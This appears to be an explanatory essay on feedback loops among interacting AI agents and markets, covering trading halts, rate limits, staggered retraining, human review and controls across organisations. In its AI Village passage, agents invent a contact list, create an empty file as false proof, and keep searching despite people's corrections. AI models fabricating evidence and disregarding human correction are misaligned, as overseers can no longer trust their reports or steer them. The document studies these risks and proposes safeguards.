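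When a system switches to a fallback, its behaviour looks unusual to everyone else. In the 2010 flash crash, firms that paused trading left fewer buyers for the others. During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed.

Pausing one system can enlarge a disturbance by causing others to pause. Suppose ten trading programs each pause at a different fall in price, the first at 3%, the second at 4%, and so on up to 12%. Each pause removes a buyer and lowers the price by another percentage point. A 3% fall pauses the first program, which takes the fall to 4% and pauses the second. This continues until all ten have paused and the price is down 13%.

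Two changes would prevent this. If each program halved its trading instead of stopping, lowering the price by only half a point, the fall would end at 3.5%. If the limits were two points apart, it would end at 4%. Each company can introduce a gradual fallback like this by itself, but it would stay exposed to conditions its program wasn't built for. To space the limits, competitors would have to agree on them, and the company with the widest limit would have to keep trading after the others had stopped.

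Developers could also make fallback behaviour familiar to other agents. If every agent announced a pause with the same standard message, other developers could include that message in training. They would still have to train their agents to handle many such messages arriving at once.

### Limits on speed and size

A rate limit restricts how much a system can change its output in a given time. The two Amazon sellers' prices for the book rose by about 27% a day, so they doubled roughly every three days. With a limit of 1% a day, doubling would have taken ten weeks. The prices would still have risen, but the sellers would have had much longer to notice. A fixed ceiling of $200 would have stopped the rise. Both rules also delay or block justified changes, such as a higher price for a book that has become rare.

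An operator can also limit agents by rejecting conflicting requests, as in the mobile-network experiment, but some agents then don't get the changes they asked for.

### Trading halts since 2010

The US share market already had a rule for halting all trading in 2010, but the flash crash did not trigger it. The rule required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading at that time of day.

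Regulators and exchanges introduced a more sensitive rule in 2013. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 index now stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Individual shares also have price bands, which for most of the day stop a large company's shares from trading more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The bands prevent trades at absurd prices, such as the trades at a penny and at $100,000 in 2010.

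The bands can cause trouble when many shares reach them together. On 24 August 2015, they triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold collections of shares or other assets. So many pauses made it hard for traders to tell what the funds were worth, and some became less willing to trade them.

Traders may also rush to sell before a halt they expect, which economists call the magnet effect. In a 1994 model by Subrahmanyam, traders sell early because they fear being unable to sell later. In a more recent model by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, a halt rule can increase volatility and make prices more likely to reach the threshold that triggers it.

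China's experience fits these models. In January 2016, it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a closure for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on the first day and again three days later, when the whole trading day lasted less than half an hour. The authorities then suspended the rule. The second limit was so close to the first that anyone who still wanted to sell after the halt had good reason to hurry. However, investors were already worried about China's economy and currency, so prices might have fallen just as far without the rule.

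The US halt took effect four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The index did not go on to fall by 13%, the second limit, on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed the market as intended. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt. The wider gap between the first two US limits may also have given traders less reason to rush.

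For AI agents, this suggests that the rules for a halt need as much testing as the agents. An agent that has learned when a halt is likely could sell before it happens, even if nobody designed the agent to do so. Less predictable halts would make this harder, but they would also make it harder for honest traders to plan.

### Staggered updates and fewer agents

Staggering updates can keep systems from all correcting the same error at once. Suppose ten companies' navigation apps together send 1,000 too many cars over a bridge each morning, and each app, when retrained, shifts enough cars to correct 25% of the error. If all ten retrain in the same week, they divert 2,500 cars, which leaves the bridge with 1,500 too few. Retraining together again leaves it with 2,250 too many. If they instead retrain one per week, each on the latest traffic, the excess falls to 750 after one week, 563 after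 two, and about 56 after ten.

If companies stagger their retraining, they need to agree on an order, and the last company has to use an outdated model for most of the cycle. Staggering also achieves little unless each update affects the data before the next company retrains. The evidence for staggering is mathematical, and Piliouras and Yu's proof of chaos doesn't show that staggered learners would be stable.

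Limiting the number of agents lowers the gain if their influences add up, as with the websites that became unstable when a fourth joined. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) offers weak evidence from language models. Without being able to communicate, copies of one model coordinated well in most two-player games but much less reliably in team games. Each game lasted only one round, so the results don't show whether errors grow over time. A lower limit also means that less work can be done in parallel, or that fewer companies can take part in a market.

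### Returning to an outside reference

How often people need to check a loop depends on how fast deviations grow and how much of them each check removes. Suppose a deviation grows by 10% with each exchange and a person removes 90% of it at every check. With checks every 10 exchanges, the deviation fades, because it grows to 2.6 times its original size before the first check and is then cut to 0.26 times that size. With checks every 30 exchanges, it grows 17-fold and is still 1.7 times its original size after the first check. Checks need to be less than about 24 exchanges apart for the deviation to shrink.

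The checks also have to be reliable. Reid and colleagues warn that people who review large numbers of agent decisions tire and begin to trust those decisions too readily. They suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and inserting known errors to measure how many the reviewer catches. If the queue becomes too long, the agents should wait, so checking slows the system down as well as taking staff time.

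Clearing an agent's conversation history removes any odd behaviour the history was sustaining. Reid and colleagues recommend shortening or summarising the history, because false agreement tends to build up over many rounds. But the agent may lose information it needs, and errors stored elsewhere remain. In the editing tests by Laban and colleagues, the documents got worse even though every edit took place in a new session.

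Errors can persist in shared files, as happened in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. Reid and colleagues recount that OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025 while four agents were organising an event. Asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days. People repeatedly told them that it wasn't real, but the search ended only when someone stepped in and stopped it. Mixing models from different companies did not stop the error from spreading.

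Systems that retrain can use fresh real data as a reference. Keeping the original human text helps prevent model collapse, but that text doesn't record later changes in the world. Developers may therefore have to pay for new measurements or for writing whose origin they can verify.

### Controls between organisations

A company that runs all the agents in a system can impose any of these remedies. Reid and colleagues point out that the company loses this power when another organisation's agents join, and that control then depends increasingly on shared rules and public infrastructure. The company may not notice the change. For example, if a customer starts using an agent to contact the company's service desk, a system designed for people now includes an agent the company doesn't govern.

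The next table lists some of the controls they describe, mainly for agents within one organisation, and the drawbacks of using each across several organisations. Their framework draws on other researchers' experiments, few of which test agents from separate companies.

| Control | Cost between organisations | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed message formats with required fields | Companies must agree on a format, and agents can't send anything it leaves out | Indirect: a private two-field form reduced echoing |
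| An agent that argues against the majority | Longer discussions | Zhu and colleagues found that it reduced conformity |
| Agents built on different models | More suppliers and more testing | Did not stop the false contact list |
| Labels that show who created a shared file and on what evidence | Extra work, and companies must trust each other's labels | Proposed |
| Answers given before agents see each other's | An extra round | Proposed |
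| Caps on the number of sub-agents (helpers that an agent starts itself) | Slower work | Proposed |
| Saved states to return to after a fault | Lost work, and no way to reverse another company's actions | Proposed |
| A compulsory delay before decisions affect a market | Slower trade, and older information | Proposed |

Reid and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system before release. Developers would assemble all the agents in a closed environment, introduce faults such as delayed replies or corrupted messages, and measure whether the system contains the fault or makes it larger. Such a test could reveal a loop gain above 1. If the agents belonged to different companies, each company would have to give the others access to a working copy of its agent, and the test would have to be repeated whenever a company changed its model. A company that negotiates against the others would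 have good reason to refuse, because the others could use the copy to search for its agent's weaknesses.
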